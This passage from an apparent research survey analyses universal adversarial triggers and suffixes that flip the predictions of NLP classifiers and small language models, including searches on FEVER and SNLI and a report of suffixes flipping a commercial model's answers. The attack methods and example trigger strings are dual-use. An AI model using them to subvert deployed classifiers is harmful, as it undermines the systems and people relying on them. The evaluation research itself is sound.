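| MRPC | 77 (−28.1) | 73 (−45.3) | 73 (−40.6) |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 74 (−16.4) | 69 (−0.8) | 49 (−14.1) |
| PIQA (which of two practical solutions works?) | 64 (−6.3) | 48 (−0.8) | 55 (−3.1) |

Most of these drops are far smaller than those on SNLI in 2019, and the largest may be misleading. Phi-1.5's accuracy on MRPC fell by the same 45.3 points with four, six and ten tokens, from 73% to about 28%. The two accuracies add up to about 100%, as they would if the model had labelled every pair a paraphrase before the attack and no pair a paraphrase afterwards. Its results on RTE fit the same pattern. If so, the suffix switched the model's default answer, and the model had little ability to recognise paraphrases in the first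 place. The drop from 91% on SST-2 is better evidence, because Qwen2 could clearly do that task.

When the prompt contained four worked examples, the drop disappeared for Phi-1.5 on MRPC but grew for Qwen2 on all five tasks, for instance from 17 to 30 points on SST-2. Soor and colleagues write that such examples weaken the attack, which the Qwen2 results contradict.

*Universal Adversarial Suffixes for Language Models Using Reinforcement Learning with Calibrated Reward* (2025) tests the same models and tasks with a different search. The search samples suffixes, measures the loss each one causes and makes the tokens of successful suffixes more likely to be sampled again. On Qwen2, a six-token suffix cut MRPC accuracy from 74% to 24%, and a ten-token suffix cut SST-2 accuracy from 89% to 68%.

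The two papers each report a four-token rerun of the 2019 method against the language model Qwen2, and their results disagree. With no worked examples in the prompt, accuracy fell by at most 3 points in the rerun by Soor and colleagues, but by 7 to 21 points in the reinforcement-learning paper. With four examples, the rerun by Soor and colleagues cut MRPC accuracy by 41 points, more than their own suffix did, but cut accuracy on the other tasks by at most 4 points. Soor and colleagues describe a version that takes a step in embedding space and then looks up the nearest token. Wallace and colleagues used a different search, and the nearest-token version did worst in the comparison by Arockiaraj and colleagues. The small drops that Soor and colleagues found without worked examples are therefore weak evidence that the original search would fail.

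None of the three models has more than about 1.5 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the much larger models of 2026. But at least one commercial model is vulnerable to universal suffixes: Jev, which chooses among answers set by a developer. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) flipped Jev's answers on 43% of unseen documents with one suffix per dataset.

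## Why do the strongest triggers change the correct label?

The universal objective depends only on the probability the classifier gives the target label. A trigger can raise that probability by adding a word that makes the target label correct. The clearest example is an attack on a fact-checking classifier, in which the strongest triggers were mostly words like "nothing" and "nobody".

### The attack on FEVER

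Atanasova and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to label claim-evidence pairs from FEVER as supported, refuted or "not enough information" (NEI). They then used Wallace and colleagues' search, starting from "a", to find a single token to put in front of the claim. They ran a separate search for each of the six possible changes in prediction, such as from supported to refuted, and kept the ten strongest triggers.

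They measured the classifier's performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of claims given a label that should have it) and recall (the share of claims that should have the label that get it). Macro F1, the average over the three classes, was .866 without a trigger. With triggers, it averaged .602 over the six directions. A second model estimated how much each trigger changed a claim's meaning by scoring semantic textual similarity (STS). The scale nominally runs from 0 to 5, although claims without a trigger averaged 5.14.

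The table gives F1 on the source class and the drop in similarity, both averaged over the ten triggers, and lists the three strongest triggers for each direction.

| Direction | F1 without trigger | F1 with trigger | Drop in similarity | Strongest triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported → refuted | .938 | .060 | 0.86 | only, nothing, nobody |
| Supported → NEI | .938 | .611 | 0.63 | neither, none, Neither |
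| Refuted → supported | .846 | .749 | 0.40 | some, Sometimes, Some |
| Refuted → NEI | .846 | .715 | 0.34 | recommended, Recommend, Supported |
| NEI → refuted | .817 | .685 | 0.77 | Only, nothing, nobody |
| NEI → supported | .817 | .793 | 0.32 | nothing, existed, area |

The attack from supported to refuted did by far the most damage and also reduced similarity the most. Atanasova and colleagues count eight negation words among the 18 triggers. Only four of the eight are distinct, because "nothing" appears three times and "nobody" and "neither" appear twice each. All eight come from attacks on supported or NEI claims.

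The strongest trigger was "only", which cut F1 on supported claims to .014. "Nothing" cut it to .017 and "nobody" to .036. The paper's text attributes the .014 to a negation word, but its table of triggers lists that score for "only", which is not one of the eight negation words.

F1 does not show which wrong label the classifier chose. On NEI claims, the trigger "nothing" gives an F1 of .638 whether the target label was "refuted" or "supported", so the score seems to count any prediction other than NEI as a success.

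### Why the search finds them

Writing $x'$ for a text with the trigger attached, $f$ for the classifier, $g$ for the gold label and $\tilde{y}$ for the target, the share of predictions that land on the target has two parts:

$$P\big(f(x')=\tilde{y}\big) = P\big(f(x')=\tilde{y},\; g(x')=\tilde{y}\big) + P\big(f(x')=\tilde{y},\; g(x')\neq\tilde{y}\big)$$

When a trigger changes a classifier's prediction, the new prediction may be a correct answer to a text whose gold label has also changed, or it may be a mistake. An attacker who wants to expose faults cares only about the mistakes, but the search rewards both equally.

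When a classifier is accurate, a trigger that changes the correct label will usually change the prediction too. Suppose a classifier labels 85% of refuted claims correctly, and a trigger turns every supported claim into a refuted one. If the classifier is as accurate on the new claims as on ordinary ones, it will correctly label 85% of them "refuted". To change as many predictions without changing the correct label, a trigger would have to make the classifier wrong on 85% of the claims.

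Wallace and colleagues saw this problem in sentiment analysis and barred sentiment words there, but they describe no such ban for SNLI. Their SNLI triggers included "nobody", "nothing", "none" and "never". When Arockiaraj and colleagues ran the search on film reviews without a ban, it found the trigger "vividly thought-provoking captivating", which turned negative predictions positive.

This explanation fits the FEVER triggers "nothing" and "nobody", which we would expect from a search for words that make "refuted" correct. It fits "neither" and "none" less well, because they came from a search aimed at NEI. If "none" turns a supported claim into a refuted one, as Atanasova and colleagues argue, NEI is still the wrong label. The classifier may have predicted NEI because the string is hard to interpret, or it may have predicted "refuted", which would lower F1 just as much.

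### What the words do to a sentence

Negative quantifiers such as "nobody", "nothing" and "none" mean that no person or thing fits a description. Using one as the subject of a sentence can reverse the sentence's meaning. For example, "Nobody is sleeping" contradicts "A man is sleeping". But a trigger goes in front of a sentence that already has a subject, so the quantifier has no grammatical role and the reader has to guess what it applies to.

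"Only" is an exclusive that often fits in front of a complete sentence and adds a second statement. "Only the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA" means that the riots took place there and that nothing else did. The sentence is obviously false, but the evidence for the original claim covers just the location of the riots and which county has the most people. Under FEVER's strict standard for refutation, the correct label is probably "not enough info" (NEI). "Only" would then have changed the gold label, and a classifier that predicted "refuted" would still be wrong.

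The similarity score is a poor measure of such changes. Claims scored 4.63 with "only" in front and 4.29 with "nothing". "Some" scored 4.69, about the same as "only", but it lowered F1 on refuted claims far less, to .687.

Evaluative words such as "lifeless" or "captivating" matter most in sentiment analysis, where the gold label is an overall verdict. They add to one side of a review without cancelling the rest. The texts in SST are single sentences, so three opinion words can be a large part of what the reader judges. The same negative trigger can therefore change the gold label of a mildly favourable sentence but leave a rave positive.

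Some triggers introduce a new subject or detail. On SNLI, "sad" moved 94% of the entailment pairs to neutral in the Decomposable Attention model (DA), and "sleeps" moved 85% of the neutral pairs to contradiction. A caption about two dogs running through a field doesn't say whether anyone is sad, but it rules out that the dogs are asleep. Longer triggers can contain most of a statement. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, used a text generator to find more fluent triggers. One of them, "the man drowned in hospital and died in", is incompatible with most photo captions and cut accuracy on neutral pairs from 87% to 3%.

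### The logic of an added clause

None of the trigger papers works out which NLI labels an added word can change, but if the trigger adds a clause, the answer follows from the labels' definitions. *Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022), a test set for how models handle negation, defines the labels by assuming the premise is true. An entailed hypothesis must then be true, a contradicted one must be false, and a neutral one can be either.

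Let $p$ be the premise, $h$ the hypothesis and $c$ the clause that the trigger adds, so that the new hypothesis is "$h$ and $c$". A premise entails two statements joined by "and" only if it entails both:

$$p \models (h \wedge c) \quad \text{if and only if} \quad p \models h \;\text{ and }\; p \models c$$

where $\models$ means "entails". If the premise contradicts $h$, it also contradicts "$h$ and $c$", because a conjunction with a false part is false. The new label therefore depends on the old one and on how the premise relates to the clause.

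| Original label | Premise entails the clause | Premise leaves it open | Premise contradicts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| Neutral | Neutral | Neutral, or contradiction if $h$ and $c$ cannot both be true | Contradiction |
| Contradiction | Contradiction | Contradiction | Contradiction |

The premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors". If the hypothesis also says that the animals are in a championship, the pair becomes neutral, and if it says instead that they are asleep, the pair becomes a contradiction. The hypothesis "The pets are sitting on a couch" contradicts the premise with or without either addition.

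A universal trigger adds the same clause to every hypothesis. To keep all the entailments, the clause must follow from every premise $p_1, \dots, p_n$, which is the same as following from the statement that at least one of them is true:

$$(p_1 \vee p_2 \vee \dots \vee p_n) \models c$$

With thousands of different captions, that statement contains very little information, so $c$ must be close to a tautology, a statement that is true whatever the facts are. "There is something in the picture" would probably work, but almost any clause with real content would break some of the entailments.

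If this is right, strong triggers for entailment pairs should be easy to find, and they were. Arockiaraj and colleagues sampled random words, kept those with the best real loss and found "sisters" and "zombie". Each cut accuracy on SNLI entailment pairs from 91% to below 1%. "Spaghetti", which they picked by hand, cut it to 20%.

A year before the first triggers for SNLI, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) used the tautology case to build test data in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*. They added "and true is true" to the hypotheses of the MNLI dataset and argued that this leaves the label unchanged. When three annotators labelled examples, the result matched the original label 91% of the time. Naik and colleagues also considered adding distracting sentences, as Jia and Liang did in reading comprehension, but rejected the idea because it would not preserve the relation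 between premise and hypothesis.

Whether a trigger changes the correct label also depends on where it is placed. If the attacker adds the clause to the premise and the two are compatible, every entailment and contradiction label stays correct, because extra information doesn't undo what already follows from the premise. Only neutral labels can change, when the clause settles whether the hypothesis is true. Wallace and colleagues put their SNLI triggers in front of the hypothesis, and Atanasova and colleagues put theirs in front of the claim, which corresponds to the hypothesis. In both cases, the evidence has to prove the added clause too.

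Not every trigger acts like an added clause. A word that negated the whole hypothesis would swap entailments and contradictions and leave neutral pairs neutral. Atanasova and colleagues write that triggers often "invert the meaning" of a text, but the FEVER results look more like the effect of an added clause. If the triggers inverted claims and the classifier understood them, negation words should have turned refuted claims into supported ones about as easily as the reverse. But none of the three strongest triggers for turning refuted claims into supported ones is a negation word, and F1 fell by only .10 in that direction.

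Unlike an added clause, "some" or "sometimes" can weaken a claim enough to make it true. "Birds can't fly" is false as a generalization, but "Some birds can't fly" is true. These words were the strongest triggers for changing the prediction from refuted to supported, so here too the search found words that can make the target label correct. Their effect was still small, perhaps because many refuted claims in FEVER name the wrong person or place, which adding "some" doesn't correct.

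### Why contradictions are harder to flip

An added clause can change a correct label from entailment to neutral or contradiction, and from neutral to contradiction, but never in the other direction. The classifiers' predictions mostly followed this pattern. On SNLI, one-word triggers lowered accuracy far less on contradiction pairs than on the others.

Arockiaraj and colleagues found the same imbalance. Their best trigger for contradiction pairs lowered accuracy from 80% to 60%. "Spaghetti", which greatly reduced accuracy on entailment pairs, raised accuracy on contradiction pairs to 90%. This makes sense if the classifier treats an out-of-place word as further evidence of contradiction.

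One of their triggers, "mars", probably turned neutral predictions into contradictions, though it seems to break the pattern because it came from a search for triggers that turn neutral into entailment. It cut accuracy from 88% to 1%, but accuracy drops whichever label replaces neutral. The same search method also returned "mars" when the goal was to turn entailment into contradiction.

In FEVER, a supported claim corresponds to entailment, a refuted claim to contradiction and a "not enough information" (NEI) claim to neutral. F1 fell by an average of .45 in the three directions where an added clause could make the target label correct, and by an average of .08 in the other three. Supported claims account for most of this difference. F1 fell by .13 both from NEI to refuted and from refuted to NEI, although an added clause can justify only the change from NEI to refuted.

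Wallace and colleagues attribute the imbalance to word overlap, which a fixed trigger cannot increase for every pair. They cite *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) for classifiers' tendency to predict entailment when overlap is high. This explanation concerns what the classifier has learned, so it does not require any gold label to change.

Tests by Naik and colleagues show that word overlap affects predictions. Adding "and true is true" keeps the label but lowers the share of words the two sentences have in common. It reduced the accuracy of six models by 10 to 27 points. The share of errors that were wrong "neutral" answers rose from 33–39% to 43–86%, depending on the model. Adding "and false is not true" instead reduced accuracy even more, but the increase was again in wrong "neutral" answers. Naik and colleagues conclude that lower overlap mattered more than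 the word "not".

Overlap alone does not explain which label DA predicts. "Nobody" and "championship" each add one word that few premises contain, so they lower overlap by about the same amount. Yet DA classified nearly all entailment pairs as contradiction when "nobody" was added and as neutral when "championship" was added. The difference must come from the words' meanings or from the labels they appeared with in the training data.

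Overlap and the logic of an added clause are therefore compatible explanations, and both predict that moving pairs to entailment will be difficult. The SNLI accuracies cannot distinguish between them, because a trigger will change entailment predictions more easily than contradiction predictions whether the classifier interprets the added word correctly or merely reacts to lower overlap.

The imbalance shrinks with longer triggers. Song and colleagues attacked ESIM by putting eight words in front of the hypothesis. Accuracy on contradiction pairs fell from 80% to 27% with their own method and to 23% with Wallace and colleagues' search. The most damaging trigger was "human humans initiate accomplishment energies near objects near". Some of these words fit almost any photo, and "human" is close in meaning to the words for people in many captions, so the classifier may have overestimated the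 overlap between the caption and the hypothesis.

These flips on contradiction pairs are better evidence of mistakes than the larger accuracy drops on entailment pairs. If the trigger only adds content, a contradicted hypothesis is still contradicted, so every new answer of "neutral" or "entailment" is wrong. The same search reduced accuracy on entailment pairs to zero, but the added words may have made many of the new answers correct.

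### Strings that are not sentences

A trigger can act as an added clause only if it means something in its new position. "Nobody a man is sleeping" is not a sentence, and readers could treat it in at least three ways. Some might ignore "nobody" as a stray word and keep the original label. Others might take the string to mean that nobody is sleeping, or that nobody is there, and call it a contradiction. Others might say that it has no label.

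Whether the classifier failed can depend on how readers interpret the trigger. For example, DA labeled entailment pairs as contradictions because of the word "nobody". DA got almost every pair wrong if readers ignore the word, but almost every pair right if they take it as a denial that contradicts the premise.

Research on scrambled text supports the view that some strings have no correct label. Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, reordered, dropped or replaced words in texts and asked crowd workers whether the results made sense. For most of these changes, the workers called 86% to 100% of the texts meaningless, compared with 8% of the originals. Gupta and colleagues argue that such a text has no correct label, because a string that isn't a sentence can neither follow from a premise nor contradict it.

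*UnNatural Language Inference* (Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2021) makes a related argument. Understanding a sentence means knowing under what conditions it would be true. A scrambled string has no such conditions, so entailment is "technically undefined" for it. Two NLI experts also labeled 200 scrambled pairs for the study. One matched the original label 58% of the time and the other 38%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

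Scrambling a sentence does much more damage than adding a one-word trigger, which leaves the original sentence whole. Readers could probably work out the meaning of "nobody a man is sleeping" more often than the meaning of a shuffled sentence, and they might agree on a label. But the intact sentence also makes it tempting to ignore the trigger, so readers could agree on the old label as easily as the new one.

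The trigger papers do not establish whether the correct label changes, because they did not have people label these strings. Atanasova and colleagues base their argument on the list of negation words, the example of "none" and the similarity scores. Their introduction presents the change of label as a finding, but their results section only hypothesises that the strongest triggers succeed partly because they reverse the meaning. Wright, a co-author, repeats the experiment's figures and both statements in a 2022 doctoral thesis, *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language*. The claims that the team asked people to label were new, fluent ones that a language model had written around the triggers. Song and colleagues showed people complete texts with triggers attached, but asked only whether they sounded natural.

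## Is the model misled by a shortcut, or does it read the trigger correctly?

We can study why classifiers change their answers even though we don't know how people would label most texts with triggers attached. When "nobody" is added to the front of an SNLI hypothesis, the classifier may predict contradiction because the meaning has changed, since a statement that nobody is there contradicts a caption about a man. Or it may use what researchers call a shortcut, predicting contradiction whenever "nobody" appears because it has learned that the word usually appears in contradictions.

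A shortcut can still lead to the right answer. If adding "nobody" makes the hypothesis contradict the caption, a classifier that only looks for that word will label the pair correctly. Evidence of a shortcut therefore doesn't prove that the gold label is still correct after the trigger is added. To show that the classifier is wrong, one needs an addition that cannot change the correct label.

### How words come to predict labels

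A dataset artefact is a word or pattern that correlates with a label because of how people collected the data. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) describes three habits of the people who wrote SNLI's hypotheses. For a contradiction, they often denied the caption, so "A boy in a large pool" led to "Nobody is in a pool". For an entailment, they used vaguer words, so a dog in a field became "An animal is outside". For a neutral hypothesis, they added something the photo couldn't confirm, for instance that a man doing tricks on a dirt bike is practising for a competition.

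A classifier can often predict the label without the premise. Román Jaimes trained ELECTRA-small on SNLI hypotheses alone, and it reached 61.6% accuracy, compared with about 33% for random guessing. The same model reached 89.4% when it also had the premises.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how strongly a word $w$ goes with a label $y$:

$$\text{PMI}(w, y) = \log \frac{p(w, y)}{p(w)\,p(y)} = \log \frac{p(y \mid w)}{p(y)}$$

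The second form, which is easier to compute by hand, divides the label's share among texts containing the word by the label's share among all texts. PMI is zero if the word carries no information about the label, and positive if the label is more common than usual when the word is present.

SNLI's three labels are about equally common, so $p(y)$ is about 1/3. "Nobody is" occurs 1,784 times in the training hypotheses, always in contradictions, which gives it a PMI of $\log 3 \approx 1.10$. No phrase can score higher, but a phrase that occurs only once, in a contradiction, scores just as high. To keep such rare words from topping the ranking, Wallace and colleagues added 100 to each word's count under every label. The table shows PMI with and without this addition, for counts from Román Jaimes and for an imaginary phrase that occurs once.

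| Phrase | Occurrences | Share in contradictions | PMI | PMI after adding 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "nobody is" | 1,784 | 100% | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| "watching tv" | 1,119 | 94% | 1.04 | 0.89 |
| "in the" | 33,127 | 42% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Imaginary phrase | 1 | 100% | 1.10 | 0.01 |

### Many triggers are artefacts

Wallace and colleagues ranked the words in SNLI's hypotheses by their pointwise mutual information (PMI) with each label, then looked up ten triggers for each target label in these rankings. "Nobody" ranked first for contradiction, and all ten contradiction triggers were above the 97th percentile. They included "nothing" and "never", but also "cats", "aliens" and "zombies". Eight of the ten neutral triggers were above the 98th percentile. The match was weaker for entailment, where five triggers were above the 95th percentile but "conspicuous" was at the 22nd.

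They also skipped the search and simply tried words with high PMI for contradiction. Putting "no", "tv" or "naked" in front of the hypothesis cut the Decomposable Attention model's accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.5% to 2.3%, 1.5% and 3.8%, respectively. An attacker with the training data could find a strong trigger just by counting words.

Singla and colleagues approached the question from the model's side. They used entropy to measure how well the words in their class impressions, the generated texts that replace training data, predict a label:

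$$H(Y \mid w) = -\sum_{k} p(k \mid w) \log_2 p(k \mid w)$$

With three labels, a word's entropy ranges from 0 bits if it always appears with the same label to about 1.58 bits if it is spread evenly over all three. On film reviews, SNLI and paraphrase pairs, words from the class impressions had lower average entropy than randomly chosen words, so the models had evidently learned which words go with which labels. But many of the SNLI impression words were not strong artefacts, since they averaged only the 68th to 71st percentile by PMI, compared with about the 50th expected for random words.

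In another test, Singla and colleagues generated class impressions from hypotheses alone and searched for triggers on those. The search found "monkeys", "zebras" and "cats", each of which cut ESIM's accuracy on entailment pairs from 91% to below 1%. So a search can find a strong trigger for a sentence-pair task without using the first sentence.

They also took words from one label's impressions and put them in front of real hypotheses with another label. "Nap" cut accuracy from 91% to 2% on what the paper calls contradiction pairs. Elsewhere in the paper, the model's accuracy is 91% on entailment pairs and 79% on contradictions, so the two names are probably swapped. In the tests that started from 79%, no word brought accuracy below 65%.

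### Do self-attention models depend less on artefacts?

Li and colleagues asked whether the link between triggers and artefacts holds outside NLI. Some of their triggers for making a classifier label news stories as business are clear artefacts. "Quickinfo" occurs 1,813 times in the training data and "hellip", the HTML code for an ellipsis, occurs 80 times, always in business stories. Adding "hellip" to a sports report does not make it business news, so a classifier that changes its answer because of the word is wrong.

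Li and colleagues found weaker artefacts among the triggers for self-attention models. For example, "restrain" is a trigger word for Yelp, but only 8 of its 41 occurrences are in the target class. They also tested the five words with the highest PMI on film reviews. Each word changed an LSTM's prediction to the target class for 10% to 20% of the reviews, a convolutional network's for 10% to 50%, and a self-attention model's for none. They conclude that self-attention makes a model more robust to artefacts.

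This test is less informative than it looks, because the PMI formula has no smoothing. "Refreshingly" appears in the target class 10 times out of 10, which gives it the highest possible PMI, yet it ranks only 4,305th, so thousands of words must be tied for first. The "top five" may well be words that appear only once or twice in the training data, and no model would learn much from those.

The film-review counts are also suspicious. The target class was "negative", but the table puts every occurrence of "refreshingly" in that class and only one in 30 occurrences of "mess", which would make more sense for positive reviews. If the classes are swapped, "mess", a trigger for a self-attention model, is a strong artefact of negative reviews, and the evidence supports the opposite conclusion. Self-attention also did not protect the versions with GloVe or FastText embeddings, which failed on almost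 all reviews.

### Why a high PMI does not settle the question

"Nobody" became an artefact of contradictions because of its meaning, since people wrote it to deny that anyone was in the photo. A classifier that understands "nobody" and one that has memorised its usual label will both predict contradiction, and the PMI ranking does not distinguish between them.

The same is true of "sad", which changes the classifier's prediction on entailment pairs to neutral. Neutral hypotheses often mention feelings because a caption rarely establishes how someone feels. Neutral may therefore be the right answer, whether the classifier reached it through the meaning or through word counts.

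Read literally, a caption that doesn't mention a television doesn't rule one out, and on that reading words like "tv" and "zebras" are better evidence for shortcuts. But Román Jaimes argues that SNLI's labels usually treat the caption as a complete description of everything important in the scene, so a hypothesis that adds a zebra contradicts it. This convention can't be strict, because the SNLI instructions give "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as neutral for a caption that mentions no stick.

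Wallace and colleagues found that triggers mostly failed to change other predictions to entailment. This counts against the simplest shortcut, in which each word only shifts the prediction towards its usual label. "Least", "near" and "objects" are above the 99th percentile for entailment, so with that shortcut alone they should push predictions towards entailment about as well as "nobody" pushes them towards contradiction. The models must also be using something else, such as the meaning of the sentences or the number of words the sentences share.

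### Adding a phrase that cannot change the label

To separate the two explanations, we need to add text that contains a suspected shortcut word but doesn't change the meaning. Naik and colleagues did this with tautologies. They examined a leading model's errors on the MNLI dataset and attributed 13% to strong negation words such as "no" and "not", which led the model to predict contradiction for entailed or neutral pairs. They then added "and false is not true" to every hypothesis in the development set, so one hypothesis became "The country's history has been turbulent and false is not true".

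Because the phrase leaves all three labels correct, any drop in accuracy means the classifier has made new mistakes. "And true is true", which has no negation, serves as a comparison. A third version adds "and true is true" to the premise five times.

Odd phrasing could still confuse people. Annotators' answers matched the original label for 85% of the pairs with the longer premise, compared with 91% for "and true is true", which is similar to ordinary agreement on MNLI. Naik and colleagues give no separate figure for "and false is not true".

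In 2020, Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo repeated the tests on RoBERTa, XLNet and BERT in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*. These models are transformers, pre-trained networks built from many layers of self-attention. The table gives percentage accuracy on texts of the same genres as the training data, with the 2018 models first.

| Model | No addition | "and true is true" | "and false is not true" | Longer premise |
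|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked LSTM | 74.2 | 47.2 | 39.5 | 48.2 |
| LSTM with gated attention | 73.7 | 58.3 | 52.4 | 63.7 |
| LSTM with mean pooling and attention | 71.3 | 53.7 | 49.5 | 48.6 |
| InferSent (LSTM) | 70.3 | 50.0 | 46.8 | 58.7 |
| Basic LSTM | 70.2 | 57.0 | 51.4 | 49.7 |
| Bag of words | 63.5 | 53.6 | 43.7 | 48.0 |
| RoBERTa | 90.0 | 64.3 | 59.0 | 87.5 |
| XLNet | 89.2 | 71.0 | 60.0 | 87.2 |
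| BERT | 86.0 | 61.2 | 57.3 | 83.7 |

All nine models made many new mistakes, but the negation was not the main cause. "And false is not true" lowered accuracy by only 3 to 11 points more than "and true is true". The extra errors of the 2018 models were also "neutral" answers, not contradictions, which is evidence against a simple link from "not" to contradiction. Naik and colleagues attributed these errors to lower word overlap.

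That explanation works less well for the transformers. When Aspillaga and colleagues added "and true is true" to the hypothesis once, XLNet's accuracy fell by about 20 points. With five copies, overlap was lower still, but accuracy was almost back to normal. The models also failed in different ways. With "and false is not true", more than 90% of the errors by BERT and XLNet were entailment pairs labelled neutral, whereas 85% of RoBERTa's were neutral pairs labelled entailment.

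Aspillaga and colleagues also removed the premises and found that the transformers scored about 35%, no better than always giving the most common label. They take this as evidence that the transformers relate the two sentences instead of relying on artefacts. But these models were always trained with a premise, and may have given the same answer whenever it was missing. ELECTRA-small, which was trained without premises, learned many clues from SNLI's hypotheses.

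Training on the added phrase taught one model to handle that phrase but not a different one. Naik and colleagues retrained the basic LSTM on examples with "and false is not true", and its accuracy on that test rose from 51% to 69%. When the test used "green is not red" instead, the retrained model scored 49%. The stacked LSTM reached only about 49% on either phrase, and its ordinary accuracy fell from 74% to 67%.

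A Spanish version of the test gave a result similar to the 2018 one. *ESNLIR* (2025) introduced a dataset with four labels and tested XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual transformer. Adding "y falso no es verdadero" ("and false is not true") lowered accuracy on entailment pairs from 68% to 58% and on contrasting pairs from 66% to 58%, but raised it on neutral pairs from 70% to 74%. If the model had linked negation with contrast, accuracy on contrasting pairs should have gone up.

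### Keeping the word and changing the premise

Román Jaimes tested for shortcuts by changing the premise instead of the hypothesis. The test started with 468 SNLI pairs whose hypotheses contain strong artefacts. A language model edited each premise so that the correct label changed. For example, for the hypothesis "The boys are outside", it edited the premise to move two boys on a trampoline indoors. A classifier that used only the hypothesis would give the same answer before and after the edit, so it could never get both right.

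ELECTRA-small got both right for 63.5% of these pairs, and for 81.0% after further training on similar examples. So its predictions usually depended on the premise, even when the hypothesis contained a strong artefact. The shortcut and the meaning can both influence the same prediction, and a strong trigger may succeed because both favour the same label.

### Large language models

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, repeated the negation test on general language models. They used 3,000 MNLI pairs and added one of six phrases, randomly chosen, to each hypothesis. The phrases included "and false is not true", "and green is not red" and "and no square is a circle". The table gives accuracy in per cent for five of the models when the prompt contained no worked examples. In the last two columns, the prompt also asked the model to reason step by step before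 answering.

| Model | Direct answer | Direct, with phrase | Step by step | Step by step, with phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6 | 54.3 | 81.3 | 58.3 |
| Gemini-Pro | 76.2 | 53.1 | 72.7 | 65.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 74.5 | 59.7 | 79.0 | 62.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 57.7 | 52.4 | 60.3 | 56.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.7 | 39.8 | 64.7 | 51.5 |

GPT-4 lost 31 points, about as many as RoBERTa lost in 2020. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the drop for every model in the table except Llama 3 70B. Unlike the 2018 models, GPT-4 predicted contradiction more often when the phrase was present, as expected of a model that links negation words with that label.

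However, a careful reader might not accept two of the six phrases as tautologies. "And nothing comes from nothing" is a philosophical claim, and "and history never change" is ungrammatical and arguably false. These two phrases appear in only about a third of the pairs, and an added clause cannot change the label of a contradiction, so the correct label might have changed in about 22% of the pairs. Even if GPT-4 got all of those pairs wrong only because the label changed, at least 9 of the 31 points would still be mistakes.

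The same phrases reduced accuracy much less on film reviews. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 93.0% to 90.2%, and the largest drop among the eight models tested was 8 points. The models labeled more reviews negative, so the negation words had a weak influence.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026), three of seven small open-weight models scored above 85% on all three controlled tests of negation in NLI. Such models can often work out how a negation affects a sentence, so they might also respond correctly to "nobody". But these tests don't show whether the models would ignore a negation that makes no difference.

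### Which explanation fits which trigger

A trigger most clearly misleads the classifier when adding it doesn't change the correct label, as with "hellip", "and true is true", "zoning tapping fiennes" and the character string "u^{b". The last two needn't be artefacts, because a classifier can be wrong about a trigger without having learned a shortcut for it. "U^{b" probably never occurs in the training data, so the classifier can't have learned a label for it. Wallace and colleagues similarly found that word associations could not fully explain their triggers for question-answering systems, because some of the words never appeared near the relevant kind of answer in the data.

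Opinion words such as "lifeless" better fit the explanation that the model reads the trigger correctly, because a classifier should take them into account when it judges a review. Words that add a detail could fit either explanation, depending largely on the label the classifier chooses. "Sad" and "championship" moved entailment pairs to neutral, which is correct if the word counts as a new claim. "Cats" and "zombies" came from searches aimed at contradiction. That label is too strong for a detail that the caption merely leaves out, unless the caption counts as a complete description, so these triggers are better evidence of a shortcut.

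The evidence doesn't show whether the model reads "nobody" and "nothing" correctly or uses them as shortcuts. "Not" rarely produced false contradictions in the 2018 tests, but this doesn't show that "nobody" worked through its meaning, because a classifier could ignore "not" and still have a shortcut for "nobody". "Not" is a much weaker artefact. In SNLI, it is even at the 96th percentile for entailment, while "nobody is" appears only in contradictions. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) cites earlier findings that negation is rare in NLI datasets and that removing it often doesn't change the label.

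The same doubt applies to the negation triggers for FEVER. Román Jaimes notes that phrases such as "did not" are strongly associated with refuted claims in that dataset, so a classifier could have learned to predict "refuted" from the negation alone.

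## How can one tell whether the correct label survived?

The most reliable way to tell whether a trigger changed the correct label is to have people label the new text. Models can give a cheaper estimate, but they make mistakes too. The largest human studies cover attacks that replace words or characters, so their figures don't apply directly to triggers.

### Four possible outcomes

Adding a trigger to a text that the classifier labelled correctly may change the prediction, the gold label, both or neither.

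| | Gold label stays | Gold label changes |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction flips | Mistake (a valid success for the attacker) | Correct if the prediction matches the new label |
| Prediction stays | Correct | Mistake (the classifier missed the change) |

The valid success rate is the share of inputs whose prediction flips while the gold label stays the same:

$$P(\text{valid success}) = P(\text{flip}) \times P(\text{label kept} \mid \text{flip})$$

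The attacker can read the first factor off the classifier's output. The second requires new labels for the texts that flipped.

Suppose trigger A flips the predictions on 95 of 100 film reviews but changes the gold label of 80 of those. Trigger B flips 30 and changes the gold label of 3 of those. A has 15 valid successes and B has 27, so B exposes more faults even though A's attack success rate is more than three times as high. Measured against the old labels, the classifier's accuracy with A is 5%. If the five reviews that didn't flip kept their labels, the classifier got 85 of the 100 right. If those five labels changed too, it got 80 right, and the five predictions counted as correct were wrong.

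With three labels, a classifier's new prediction can be wrong even when the trigger changes the correct label, because the two can change to different labels. This probably happens when adding "only" to supported FEVER claims changes the prediction to "refuted". The valid success rate doesn't count these mistakes.

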